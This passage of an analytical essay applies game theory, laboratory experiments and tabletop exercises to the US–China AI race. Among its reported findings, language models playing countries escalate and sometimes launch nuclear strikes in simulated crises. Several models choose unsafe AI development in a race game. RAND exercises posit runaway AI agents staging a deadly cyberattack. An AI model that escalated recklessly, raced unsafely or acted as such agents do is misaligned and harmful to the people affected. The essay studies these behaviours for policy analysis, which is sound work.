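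The calculation is less favourable under the deterrence model. If A's gesture emboldens B, so that mutual arming is worth only 2 to A from then on, a failed attempt leaves A with 19 and the threshold rises to about 31%. The gesture also has to look sincere to B. In August 1985 Mikhail Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests and invited the United States to do the same. The Reagan administration dismissed this as propaganda and kept testing, and after about 18 months the Soviet Union resumed its own tests.

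### What Americans and Chinese believe about each other's AI aims

*The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026), an article in Lawfare, collects American statements about a race with China. The White House's 2025 AI Action Plan opens by declaring a race for "global dominance". Vice President Vance fears that a pause could leave Americans "enslaved" to AI under Chinese control. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth argues that moving too slowly is riskier than imperfect alignment (AI whose aims don't quite match those of its users). Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer warns that a country that falls behind on AI will fall behind everywhere. They all think that holding back alone would be terrible (a very low S in the matrix), and they assume that China would press on.

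Chan (2026), in *China is scared of AI*, describes a different rival. Chinese AI companies are working on AI that improves itself, but they have less computing power and think progress is still far from taking off. Officials seem to agree, and focus on securing supply chains and spreading AI throughout the economy. They worry about deepfakes of political leaders, chatbots that say the wrong thing about Taiwan or Tiananmen Square, and unrest that could bring down the Communist Party. This fits RAND's suggestion that China may care more about spreading AI than about reaching the frontier first.

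The evidence does not show that China secretly wants a slowdown. Chan says Chinese companies are trying to move faster to close the gap with American models, and he asks why Beijing would agree to slow down when it doesn't see a crisis coming. Chinese concern about cyberattacks and runaway AI is growing, though the signs of it are limited so far. Xi mentioned "loss of control" in July, and state media covered the Hugging Face break-in widely.

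Plous's three conditions are therefore only partly met for AI. There is good evidence that each government suspects the other of seeking an advantage, and some evidence that each fears being the only one to hold back. Nobody has shown that either government prefers a mutual slowdown to every other outcome, and President Trump has publicly refused one. The case for a perceptual dilemma is stronger for narrower dangers. Chan argues that neither country wants terrorists to make viruses with AI, or autonomous systems to accidentally hack its companies. Two governments could be in a perceptual dilemma over runaway agents and close to deadlock over the pace of research.

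In October 2026, after the US Department of Homeland Security told federal civilian agencies to remove the Chinese company DeepSeek's AI from their systems, a Chinese scholar at Fudan University wrote in the Global Times that Washington suffers from "hegemonic anxiety". On this view, the United States treats any narrowing of its lead as an attack on its security, and might use the language of arms control to lock in its advantage. The article describes a spiral in which American restrictions lead China to build up its own technology and defences, which Washington sees as a new threat and answers with more restrictions.

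In that account, the spiral starts in Washington. The National Institute for Public Policy (2021), an American think tank, argues the opposite about nuclear weapons, that American programmes since the 1960s have been reactions to what opponents built. Each account presents its own side as reacting and leaves out that side's provocations, as the handout's psychological explanation would predict. One of the two could also be right. And an article in a state newspaper shows what Beijing is willing to have said, which may differ from what its leaders believe.

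A rival can also misjudge what the other side would see as punishment. *Deterrence and Perception*, an article by Jervis, points out that one side may welcome what the other intends as a penalty, like Br'er Rabbit, the folk-tale rabbit who begs his captor not to throw him into the brier patch where he grew up. American chip controls hurt Chinese developers, but they also give Beijing a reason to build the domestic chip industry it wants anyway. Threatening more controls may therefore deter less than Washington expects.

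### Is the race itself a misperception?

Arbel and Tokson think that both governments misjudge the prize as well as each other. They don't see in AI the finish line that a race needs. Knowledge leaks so quickly that a leader often helps its followers. OpenAI's release of o1 in September 2024 showed that models could improve greatly by reasoning for longer before answering, and four months later DeepSeek released a model that did the same. In RAND's terms, the difference between first and second place (A − B) is smaller than politicians think, which reduces the gain from accelerating.

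Arbel and Tokson also call the race a "hyperstition", a belief that comes true because people act on it. Each country's investment convinces the other that the race is real, and the other invests more. The matrices above show the same process, except that if Arbel and Tokson are right, Washington and Beijing would still be mistaken about their own payoffs even if each understood the other perfectly, so reassurance wouldn't be enough. Plous had also said in 1985 that neither side's view of the payoffs matched the true utilities.

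Arbel and Tokson's argument depends most on what happens if AI starts to improve itself. They accept that a lead could then last, but expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity to prevent it. Many people at the leading American companies would disagree with this forecast. A politician who thinks self-improving AI is close can accept everything Arbel and Tokson say about past leaks and still want to race.

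### A reassuring move that alarmed the other side

Even a government that sincerely wants to reassure its rival may fail. An article in War on the Rocks describes a crisis simulation between American and Chinese participants in the 2010s. The US military funded the simulation, and the article's author helped to organise it. During an imagined dispute between China and the Philippines, the American team moved an aircraft carrier away from the disputed waters, expecting this to calm Beijing. The Chinese team was alarmed because it thought the carrier was now ideally placed to launch attacks and harder to hit.

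Both teams' interpretations were understandable. A carrier further away is both less provocative and better protected, and a rival's existing view of its owner affects which it gives more weight. A single episode in an exercise can't show how often this happens, but it shows how a concession can lower a rival's trust.

Amodei's proposal for a slowdown met a similar response in September, when the Global Times attacked it as an attempt to hold China back. If an American laboratory delayed a release to test it for longer, Beijing might likewise suspect it of hiding its best model. This is a practical argument for inspections, because an inspector's report is harder to reinterpret than a proposal or a delay.

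### When the threat is real

The same War on the Rocks article that criticises inflated views of China also reports that China has restricted exports of critical minerals to the United States. It adds that, according to American intelligence and cybersecurity agencies, China has broken into the networks of American critical infrastructure to prepare for disruption in a crisis. Arbel and Tokson, who think the race is an illusion, report Anthropic's finding that three Chinese companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude and trained their models on its answers. This shows that rivals can copy a leader's advances, which is a reason not to race, but also that some Chinese companies will break the rules to catch up.

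The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) argues that hostile political goals drive rivals' weapons programmes and that these rivals use arms control to gain an advantage over the United States. If this is true of China, its payoffs are those of a prisoner's dilemma or a deadlock, and it would exploit a policy meant for a frightened rival. The 1955 talks are a difficult case for this view because the United States was the reluctant party.

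Rivals can also underestimate each other. *Misperception and the Causes of War* (Levy, 1983) lists failing to prepare or to try to deter the adversary among the ways misperception leads to war, alongside spirals and arms races. American forecasters overestimated Soviet missile numbers in 1958, which fed fears of a missile gap, then made the opposite mistake in the 1960s. Albert Wohlstetter's *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?* (1974) showed that official forecasts in that decade repeatedly fell short of the number of missiles the Soviet Union went on to deploy.

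Which error is worse depends on the payoffs. In the matrices above, a country that mistakes a cautious rival for an ambitious one gets 3 instead of 6, while one that mistakes an ambitious rival for a cautious one gets 1 instead of 3. But if holding back alone were worth −7, because the rival's lead would be decisive, the second error would lose the country 10. A planner who believes that can reasonably prepare for a worse rival than the evidence suggests, as a precaution. The officials who talked up the missile gap presented this kind of precaution as an estimate of Soviet strength, so voters couldn't judge whether it was worth the money.

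Some forms of insurance against an ambitious rival frighten a cautious one less than others. If American laboratories protected their model weights better and shut down fraudulent accounts, Chinese developers would lose a shortcut, but Beijing would have no new reason to fear an attack. A programme to build AI-enabled cyberweapons might protect the United States against an ambitious China just as well, but it would give a cautious China a reason to race.

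## Do real decision makers choose as the models predict?

In the models so far, even a government that misreads its rival plays the best reply given its beliefs. Experimenters have tested whether people choose this way, starting with the prisoner's dilemma.

### A hundred rounds at RAND

In January 1950, before the game had a name, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of RAND had two people play it a hundred times in a row for pennies. The players couldn't talk and saw only each other's choices. Roth (1993), in *On the Early History of Experimental Economics*, gives the payoffs in cents, with the row player's first:

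| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 0.5, 1 | −1, 2 |
| Row defects | 1, −1 | 0, 0.5* |

Defecting is dominant for both players, and both knew which round was the last, so theory predicts that both will defect in all hundred rounds. Doing so would have paid the row player nothing and the column player 50 cents, while constant cooperation would have paid the row player 50 cents and the column player a dollar.

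The row player was the economist Armen Alchian, and the column player was John Williams, who ran RAND's mathematics division. Alchian cooperated in 68 rounds and Williams in 78, and in 60 rounds they both did. Alchian earned 40 cents and Williams 65, so Alchian got 80% of the extra money he could have gained from full cooperation, while Williams got only 30% of his. According to a second-hand account by the economist Barkley Rosser, reprinted by Econlib (2013), Williams cooperated first, Alchian was slow to reciprocate, and cooperation broke down just before the end.

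Flood and Dresher thought this counted against Nash equilibrium and in favour of a "split the difference" principle. One experiment in *Some Experimental Games* (Flood, 1958) suggests that people who repeat a game start near an equilibrium and then look for a better one.

John Nash disagreed, arguing that the hundred rounds were one long game, in which a strategy includes reactions to what the other player has done. If both play a grim trigger, cooperating until the other defects, Alchian could gain at most half a cent by departing from this plan, and Williams at most one cent, in each case by defecting in the last round. So the plan isn't quite an equilibrium, but very close to one. Nash was more surprised by how badly the two had done, and wrote that "one would have thought them more rational".

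Alchian and Williams are only one pair of players, but their play bears on the argument that restraint before AGI unravels if both countries know roughly when AGI will arrive. The same backward reasoning applied to their game, and they mostly ignored it, but following it would have gained them almost nothing. In an AI race, defecting in the last round might win the whole prize, so governments would have a much stronger reason to follow the argument through.

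### How often people cooperate

In a prisoner's dilemma played once, players who care only about money never cooperate. But David Sally's 1995 review of 37 studies found an average cooperation rate of 47%, with a range from 5% to 97%. Early experiments also produced contradictory results, which Lave (1960), in *An Empirical Description of the Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, attributed to differences in technique between economists and psychologists.

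*Risk and Temptation* (Mengel, 2018) is the largest attempt to explain the differences. It is a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier results) of 96 studies with more than 3,500 participants, and it compares two incentives to defect. Risk is the loss from cooperating with a defector instead of also defecting, as a proportion of the payoff from mutual defection, (P − S)/P. Temptation is the gain from defecting against a cooperator instead of also cooperating, as a proportion of the defector's payoff, (T − R)/T. Risk best explained cooperation in games that people played once, and temptation best explained it in games with a known number of rounds. In a summary for LSE, Mengel adds that the effects didn't weaken as participants gained experience.

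The result for one-shot games depends on which games are included. Gächter, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Payoff Parameters for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma*, found that some of the pooled games weren't strictly prisoner's dilemmas, and that in others, taking turns to exploit each other gave players at least as much as mutual cooperation. When they removed these games, neither risk nor temptation had a significant effect. Cooperation still depended on how much better mutual cooperation was than mutual defection, (R − P)/R, which they call efficiency.

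They then ran three experiments of their own, with 1,993 participants. In the first, people played 15 games. In the second, students and online workers played eight games that varied one incentive at a time. Cooperation rose with efficiency, fell with temptation and didn't change with risk. In the third, each person played just one of the eight games, and only efficiency affected cooperation.

In RAND's two-country model, the benefit of mutual restraint over mutual racing (R − P) is exactly c, the danger from rushing. With a gain of 2 from speeding up, the game is a prisoner's dilemma at both c = 0.5 and c = 1.5, and in the standard solution both countries speed up. People would probably cooperate more at 1.5, because the benefit of mutual restraint is three times as large and the temptation to defect is a third as large. If governments are at all like the participants, analysts who use matrices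 can't rely on the ranking of the payoffs alone, because their size matters too.

But these indices can't predict a government's cooperation rate from its payoffs, because the indices depend on which outcome counts as zero. At c = 1 the payoffs are 7, 6, 5 and 3, and the risk index is 0.40. If AGI did a further 2 of harm to everyone at any speed, every payoff would fall by 2 and the players' incentives would be the same, but the index would rise to 0.67. In an experiment, zero means leaving with no winnings, and a country has no obvious equivalent.

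When people cooperate even though they would earn more by defecting, they refute the assumption that they care only about money, but not game theory itself. A player who dislikes exploiting a cooperator may really be in a stag hunt, even if the monetary payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma. That player is still rational in Zagare's modest sense of pursuing whatever goals one has. But analysts can then no longer infer preferences from the material stakes, which is where the payoffs in most AI matrices come from.

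### Do experienced leaders behave differently?

Most participants in these studies were students or online workers. In *The Cognitive Revolution and the Political Psychology of Elite Decision Making* (2013), Emilie Hafner-Burton, Alex Hughes and David Victor argued that this matters because experience changes how people decide. Their article reviews other people's experiments, so it has no sample or effect size of its own. The scattered evidence they gathered suggested that experienced people often reason better about what others will do, which brings them closer to the models' predictions, but can also be overconfident, which takes them further away.

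Hafner-Burton, Victor and two colleagues then tested 92 American policy professionals and 509 students, using strategic games and questions about a hypothetical trade treaty. People who were better at anticipating others' moves were more willing to ratify the treaty, an effect about twice as large as that of adding an enforcement mechanism. That is mildly encouraging for AI agreements, although cheating on a trade treaty is far less dangerous than cheating on an AI agreement.

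A second study found that elites departed further from the standard model than other people did. In *The Role of Self-Interest in Elite Bargaining* (2014), Brad LeVeck and colleagues had 102 policy and business leaders, with an average of 21 years' experience, play the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the offer is rejected, neither gets anything. In the standard model, the second player cares only about money and so accepts any positive offer. The leaders were more likely to reject low offers than students or the general public were, and more experienced leaders demanded more than less experienced ones.

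The leaders may have been protecting a reputation for toughness, which is useful in their jobs but not in an anonymous game. Either way, the result matters for side payments. In the earlier example where one country finds oversight of its AI industry expensive, country B gets 8 from racing and 7 from the arrangement. If country A paid it 1.1, B would get 8.1 and A 9.9. The model predicts that B accepts, but the leaders in LeVeck's sample might well have rejected a gain of only 0.1. An equal split of 9 each looks safer.

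Elected politicians don't appear more rational either. In *Nonrepresentative Representatives* (2018), Lior Sheffer and colleagues gave decision tasks to roughly 400 sitting members of parliament in Belgium, Canada and Israel and compared them with ordinary citizens. The politicians were more likely to keep funding a failing project because they had already spent money on it, and to stick with whichever policy the question presented as the status quo. Their attitude to risk also depended strongly on whether the question described the same outcomes as gains or losses.

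Each of these biases could affect choices in an AI matrix. Past spending on an AI programme is left out of the four payoffs because the money is gone whatever the country does next, but a politician who can't ignore it might keep racing after learning that c is higher than expected. Describing a slowdown as giving up a lead, instead of as avoiding an accident, may also change the decision, even though every payoff difference stays the same.

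Joshua Kertzer's *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior* (2022) suggests that the gap between leaders and the public is smaller than these studies imply. He pooled 162 pairs of treatments that researchers had given to both political elites and the public, and in the large majority the two groups responded in much the same way. He also examined 43 years of foreign policy surveys and found that many of the differences in opinion came from the elites' demographic traits, such as age, sex and education, rather than their expertise.

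These findings conflict less than they seem to. LeVeck measured how often each group rejected a low offer, whereas Kertzer measured how much each group's answers changed when the question changed. Suppose leaders reject an offer 60% of the time and the public 40%, and an explanation of why the offer is low reduces both figures by 15 points. LeVeck's method would show a 20-point gap between the groups, while Kertzer's would show no difference because the explanation affected both equally.

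Small samples also make gaps hard to detect. If an experimenter splits 100 leaders into two groups of 50, the estimated difference between the groups has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points. Experimenters would usually miss a real gap of ten points between leaders and the public, so a finding that they are "much the same" partly reflects how few leaders agree to take part.

Leaders seem slightly more strategic than other people in some tasks and at least as prone to bias in others. There is no good evidence that they calculate the way the models assume. No one has published comparable results for China's top leaders, so the models' assumptions about the Chinese side of the US–China game are untested.

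### Choosing alone, and for small sums

Larger sums don't seem to eliminate cooperation. Martijn van den Assem, Dennie van Dolder and Richard Thaler studied the British television show *Golden Balls*, where two contestants each secretly chose to split or steal a jackpot that averaged over $20,000. About 53% of contestants chose to split. But they could talk first, in front of an audience, and $20,000 is trivial compared with the stakes in a war or a runaway AI.

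Testing individuals is probably a bigger problem than the size of the stakes, because cabinets and boards make the important decisions. A review of 130 comparisons by Tim Wildschut and colleagues (2003) found that groups generally compete more with other groups than individuals do with other individuals. Group members can share the blame and give each other reasons to be suspicious of the other group. Cooperation rates from individual players may therefore overstate how often governments would cooperate.

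*Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making* (2022), by Kertzer and three colleagues, reports three large experiments on biases that push people towards conflict, such as discounting a proposal because a rival made it. Groups were as biased as individuals, whether they had a leader or decided as equals. Having a well-run national security council make decisions instead of one president may therefore not bring them closer to what the models predict.

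### 340 people in an AI race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* reports a 2026 experiment in which people played the two-player race described earlier, where unsafe development is faster but exposes the winner to a setback. The experimenters recruited 471 people online, and 340 finished. Each participant played a company competing against one other person's. After every round, they saw the rival's move, both positions in the race and the accumulated risk.

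The experimenters registered two hypotheses in advance, and the data supported neither. They expected more safe choices when the maximum risk of a setback was 90% than when it was 60%, but found no difference. They also expected people's attitudes to risk, measured by a choice between gambles, to predict unsafe choices, but found that they did not.

They then added a treatment with a maximum risk of 10%, where people did choose unsafe development more often. The difference was about a third of a standard deviation, a small to moderate effect. The table's benchmark is a simulated population whose members copy more successful players, and its figures come from a reconstruction by Pham and colleagues.

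| Maximum risk of a setback | Unsafe choices in the simulated population | Unsafe choices by participants after round one |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99.2% | 64.0% |
| 60% | 98.0% | 55.8% |
| 90% | 1.9% | 56.4% |

Theory predicts that people will switch from almost always choosing the unsafe option to almost never choosing it as the downside of recklessness grows, but participants' choices barely changed. They were more careful than predicted when the downside was small and much more reckless than predicted when it was large. The experimenters could make the simulation resemble the data only by making its members almost indifferent to success. With the best-fitting setting, a member who compares itself with someone earning 50 points more copies that person only 62% of the time, against 50% by chance.

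Unsafe choices were most strongly associated with the rival's last move. In one regression, a person who would choose unsafe half the time after a safe move by the rival would do so about 70% of the time after an unsafe one. Tit-for-tat players would behave this way, and the pattern fits decades of results from the repeated prisoner's dilemma. But in the preregistered model, which allows each pair its own tendency to be unsafe, the effect is much smaller and just misses significance (p = 0.057). That model may understate the effect, though, because two people who copy each other will look like a pair with a shared tendency.

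The evidence for the effect in the title is weaker. Being behind in the race is associated with significantly more unsafe choices in only one of the four regressions that include position (p = 0.048), and in two of the others the estimate has the opposite sign. Even where the association is significant, it holds only for participants who chose safe development in the previous round. Among those who had chosen unsafe development, the more common choice at 58%, being ahead went with slightly more unsafe choices. The experimenters acknowledge that these analyses were exploratory and don't establish causes.

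This experiment suggests that many people respond to recklessness by being reckless themselves, and that increasing the danger may change their behaviour less than the models predict. It does not prove that a trailing China, or a trailing laboratory, will cut corners. If governments did behave like the participants, showing Beijing that American laboratories are holding back might achieve more than persuading it that AI is dangerous.

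There are good reasons to doubt that governments resemble the participants. The prize for winning the race was worth £2. At the highest risk level, two people who always chose unsafe development could expect about 14 pence each from the race, and two who always chose safe development about £1.18, so recklessness cost a participant about a pound at worst. Participants also decided alone, within two minutes, with no legislature, no advisers and no later career at stake. In a follow-up, experimenters could easily let a setback hurt both players, as an AI accident might, but they couldn't do much about the other differences.

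### Language models in the same race

Pham and colleagues gave the same game to large language models and compared their choices with those of the human participants. Each model played only against copies of itself, in races with two players and, for two of the models, with three to five. Although the paper's title includes the word "frontier", most of the models were small and cheap.

| Maximum risk (two players) | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | GPT-5.4 nano | GPT-5 nano |
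|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 57.7% | 12.3% |
| 60% | 72.3% | 80.1% | 49.6% | 15.1% |
| 90% | 53.9% | 69.9% | 56.7% | 14.5% |

The table shows the share of unsafe choices. GPT-5.4 nano's average is almost the same as the human participants', but this is misleading because its choices depended much less on the rival's last move. That move was the main influence on human choices, with 48% of the predictive weight in a statistical model of their behaviour, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4 nano. Claude Sonnet 5 was close to the human figure, at 51%, but it chose unsafe development in only 22% of the first five rounds, against 56% for people. Claude Opus 5 came closest to the theoretical switch, with almost entirely unsafe choices at the lowest risk and almost entirely safe ones at the highest.

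People also differed from one another far more than copies of one model did. When the researchers sorted the players into eleven patterns of play, human participants appeared in every one, while 95% of GPT-5 nano's games fell into three cautious patterns. From the first five rounds, a simple classifier correctly identified Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 97% of the time but humans only 33% of the time, because their play overlapped with that of several models.

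The results for more than two players hardly support any general claim. GPT-5 nano chose unsafe development 16%, 27% and 22% of the time with three, four and five players, while GPT-5.4 nano did so 84% to 87% of the time. Each combination of model, group size and risk level had only ten races. Adding players also changed the payoffs and lengthened the instructions, so the effect of group size can't be isolated. No human data exist for these larger races.

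It isn't clear that the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, which recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17%. They didn't report the same test for the models in the table. In another trial, they replaced the words "safe" and "unsafe" with the letters P and Q, and the model's choices depended on which letter stood for which action, although this wouldn't matter to a rational player.

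For anyone studying governments, the most useful comparison is of attitudes to risk. Among people, measured risk preference had almost no relation to unsafe play (a correlation of −0.015). Among language models told to adopt a risk persona, moving from the most cautious persona to the boldest raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points. Researchers also use language models to stand in for states in war games. If an analyst asked one to play a cautious or an ambitious China in this race, its choices would mostly reflect which of those adjectives the analyst used.

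## What do role-play exercises show that a matrix cannot?

Role-play exercises let players decide what actions to take and what counts as winning. In the laboratory AI race, participants could choose only safe or unsafe development, and the experimenters had already fixed what each choice was worth. A government that fears losing to a rival can also spy on it, poach its researchers, offer it a deal or shut down a company at home, and its officials may disagree about what winning means.

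### How an exercise runs

*Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2019) describes Intelligence Rising, a role-play game about the future of AI. In the eight-player version, two people play the American government (the president and the secretary of defense), two play the Chinese government, two play Alphabet and two play Tencent (the chief executive and the head of the AI laboratory at each company). Each player gets a sheet describing their character and organisation.

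The teams first negotiate, then choose public and secret actions. The facilitator decides what the actions achieve, sometimes partly by chance. In the eight-player version, teams move along a technology tree by assigning researchers to projects and rolling one die for each. The next turn begins with news about the state of the world.

In the debrief, the facilitator reveals what the teams hid, and players judge how well they served their roles' goals and dispute rulings they found unrealistic. Avin and colleagues ask players to be realistic but not too conservative, so about one action in ten should be something the player thinks has only a 10% chance of happening.

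| | Matrix | Role-play exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Choices | the analyst lists them, usually two | players invent them, and the umpire can refuse |
| Players | fixed | they can form alliances or split |
| Goals | one number per outcome | a role description that teammates may interpret differently |
| Information | the analyst specifies who knows what | players hide things and misread one another |
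| Result | follows from the payoffs | follows from the umpire's rulings and sometimes dice |

In Intelligence Rising, stable alliances have formed between governments, between companies and their own governments, and between the heads of rival laboratories. A US–China matrix cannot represent an alliance between laboratory heads, though in 2026 the American laboratories moved some way towards one.

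Roles also change how people read the evidence. Avin and colleagues cite experiments in which people given the same data made significantly different forecasts depending on their role. A matrix includes a misreading only if the analyst writes it in beforehand, but a misreading in an exercise can surprise the organisers, as when the American team's carrier withdrawal alarmed the Chinese team.

### Political games in the Cold War

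RAND tried both methods in the 1950s. Herbert Goldhamer and Hans Speier, in *Some Observations on Political Gaming* (1959), recall that colleagues devised a Cold War game with numerical payoffs. The simplification needed to assign the payoffs made the game a doubtful guide to political strategy. Goldhamer and Speier's group instead ran four role-play games in 1955 and 1956. Teams played governments, a team called Nature supplied events that no government controlled, and referees could reject a move. The Pentagon later ran its own games, with senior officials among the players.

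Reid Pauly examined declassified records of 26 American political-military games for *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (2018). The players were reluctant to use nuclear weapons, even against opponents who had none. Their reluctance is informative because they knew that nobody would die and could have been bolder than in a real crisis. But they were playing in front of colleagues and may have wanted to look responsible. An analyst who ranked the outcomes by military advantage alone would have missed this reluctance.

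Thomas Schelling, who helped design some of these games, valued them for a related reason. He observed that nobody, however rigorous, can list the things that would never occur to them. An analyst who writes a matrix alone can include only the moves they think of.

### Intelligence Rising

By early 2020 Avin and colleagues had run more than 30 events with 3 to 70 participants each. In most of them, players chose their own roles and actions, and the resulting stories were too varied to compare. One game ended in 2035 with unemployment at 17.1% and China preparing a small city on Mars. AGI existed, and sources were between 25% and 75% confident that it was safe.

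The eight-player version made comparison easier, and some patterns emerged from a small number of games. In almost all of them, players kept putting everything they could spare into more advanced technology, even when its value was unclear and earlier advances had proved destabilising. Many found the growing list of research options overwhelming and picked one at random or settled for the first that seemed good enough.

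Players often had to cooperate on safety for anyone to do well. Cooperation came more easily if it began early, if players were sociable, or if they recognised a common danger, such as a major accident or an unsafe technology nearing completion. Players sometimes forgave sabotage and espionage once they saw such a danger. People who need each other's help may therefore not carry out the permanent punishment that the grim-trigger models assume.

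The rules probably contribute to the technology rush. Each team receives researchers every turn to spend on research or new products, so a team that wants to slow down has to leave its dice unused, which is dull for the players. The game also speeds up AI progress to fit the changes into a few turns, as Avin and colleagues say they tell players in every debrief.

The facilitators later drew lessons from 43 games totalling nearly 200 hours of play over four years. Rivals often reached international agreements but had trouble making them last. Stolen technology and sudden crises changed the course of many games, and good endings almost always required coordination between players with strong reasons to compete.

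Those lessons come from the facilitators' reflections on games they ran themselves. A facilitator who believes that races end badly will tend to rule that they do, and may then treat those outcomes as evidence for the belief. Avin and colleagues acknowledge that results in the free-form games depended heavily on the facilitator's picture of the world, and they use the debrief to challenge it. That helps, but the players have just spent several hours in a game shaped by that picture, which may make it harder for them to question.

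### RAND's crisis meetings

RAND's "Day After" exercises last only two hours, with two turns and no preparation for the players. Ten to 16 people play the heads of American departments and agencies at a National Security Council meeting, and the facilitator plays the national security adviser. An expert briefs them on a crisis 12 to 18 months in the future, they argue about what to recommend to the president, and then the crisis changes, usually for the worse.

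Rich Girven, who works on RAND's series of AGI games, reported in 2025 that his team had run 52 games across nine scenarios, with about 13 people per game and more than 1,400 player-hours in total. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now puts the number of games in the hundreds.

These exercises show what happens inside one government, which a matrix leaves out because it treats each government as a single actor. They can't show how two governments react to each other, because nobody plays China and the script sets its moves.

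| Scenario | Runs | Crisis | What players disagreed about or were unsure of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Moonshots | 6 | China starts a crash programme for AGI, then an American company claims to have it | whether being first gives a lasting advantage |
| Robot Insurgency | 4 | a huge cyberattack of unknown origin turns out to be the work of runaway AI agents | who did it, and how to respond before knowing |
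| Viral Uplift | 10 | an AI-designed virus escapes while states and other groups seek similar weapons | whether to restrict AI models or go after dangerous actors |

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes an exercise in which China commits $200 billion to reaching AGI within 12 months. Participants who worried most about falling behind wanted to speed up American development or slow down China's. Those who worried most about safety were willing to give up some of the lead for an understanding with Beijing. RAND's two-country model would have predicted this split, since the first group thought A − B was large and the second thought c was large.

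Participants also had a third disagreement, about what "AGI" meant, which the model would not have predicted. A participant's definition determined how much time they thought the government had, and therefore whether they wanted to bypass its normal procedures. In the matrix, AGI is a single event that both countries would recognise, but the participants weren't sure they would recognise it, and wanted a way to check whether the company's claim and China's timetable were true.

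*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) gives the most useful example of how an exercise can produce a matrix that nobody had thought of writing. In its scenario, a cyberattack had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and in the first turn participants didn't know who had launched it. If it was China, they saw an act of war and wanted to pre-empt a move against Taiwan, but if it was a runaway AI, they wanted China's rapid help in locking down networks. They thought it would be very difficult to do both. They also looked for measures worth taking whoever was responsible, such as protecting critical infrastructure and isolating possibly compromised data centres.

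With invented payoffs for Washington, and leaving out the possibility of terrorists, the choice looks like this:

| Response | China did it | A runaway AI did it |
|---|---|---|
| Mobilise against China | 5 | −5 |
| Cooperate closely with China | −5 | 5 |
| Strengthen defences and wait for evidence | 2 | 2 |

If p is the probability that China did it, mobilising is worth 10p − 5 and cooperating is worth 5 − 10p. Strengthening defences and waiting is the best response when p is between 30% and 70%. This is easy to calculate once the matrix has its rows and columns, which came from the exercise.

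In the second turn, officials face runaway AI agents with unknown motives, and want to understand the agents' goals and how to communicate with them. The agents clearly affect the outcome, but an analyst would have to invent their payoffs.

The exercises also revealed gaps in what officials knew. Participants wanted to shut down the most vulnerable robots, vehicles and control systems, but didn't know which ones these were or whether a coordinated shutdown was possible. Including "shut down" as a row in a matrix would have meant assuming that they could do it.

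In the exercise reported in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026), the 119 participants gave the highest priority to better biological surveillance and early warning, although they disagreed about whether AI merely strengthens existing biological threats or changes them fundamentally.

European governments have also used the format. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals exploit FlowGPT, a fictional AI model that the players' own government has backed. The government has to restrain a product it helped to create, an awkward position that a model of rival states wouldn't include.

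### Games built on AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, tells a month-by-month story in which AI speeds up its own development and becomes superhuman by the end of 2027. They drew on roughly 25 tabletop exercises and feedback from more than 100 people to develop it, and others now play exercises based on it.

*A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, a participant's account, describes a game in which each person plays a character with influence over AI and a facilitator from the AI 2027 team guides play. The players' choices can lead to endings other than the two in the published scenario, but AI capabilities advance at the pace the scenario forecasts.

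The game can explore what a government might do if AI improved as fast as the scenario assumes, but it can't provide evidence that AI will. The game and the scenario also aren't independent, because earlier exercises shaped the scenario and the scenario now shapes the exercises. If players keep ending up in a US–China race, that may partly be because the game starts with one.

Organisers can change that starting point. One participant had previously played a version in which the American president was more competent and far more worried about AI than the organisers actually expected, and led an international agreement to pause. The same participant thought the Chinese side in a later game could have pushed harder for an early deal. A group concerned with animal welfare rewrote the opening scenario and added roles for meat producers and animal advocates, and animals predictably mattered more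 in that game.

### Language models in the roles

Scheduling an exercise with senior officials takes months, so researchers have tried putting language models in the roles. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had copies of one model run eight fictional countries for 14 simulated days. Each day the countries chose from 27 actions, from sending messages to launching a nuclear attack, and a separate model described the consequences.

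The researchers tested five models with three starting scenarios: an invasion, a cyberattack and a neutral one with no crisis. All five models escalated in some runs, in ways that were hard to predict. They tended to build up arms, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. But no humans played the same game, so the study doesn't show whether people would have escalated less.

In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Max Lamparth and colleagues had 214 national security experts play in teams through a fictional US–China crisis, then simulated the same teams with language models. The broad pattern of choices was similar, but the models could be more aggressive and differed from the experts on individual actions. Results also depended on the model and on whether it chose directly for the team or first wrote out a discussion between its members.

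Those discussions were the weakest part. The simulated experts agreed with one another too readily, and giving them extreme characters, such as a pacifist or an aggressive sociopath, made no significant difference. In the study by Pham and colleagues, by contrast, a risk persona greatly changed a model's choices, but that persona belonged to a lone player. Here each persona was one voice in a group, and the models may have smoothed over the conflict. Arguments inside a team are one of the main things an exercise adds to a matrix, and the simulated teams barely argued.

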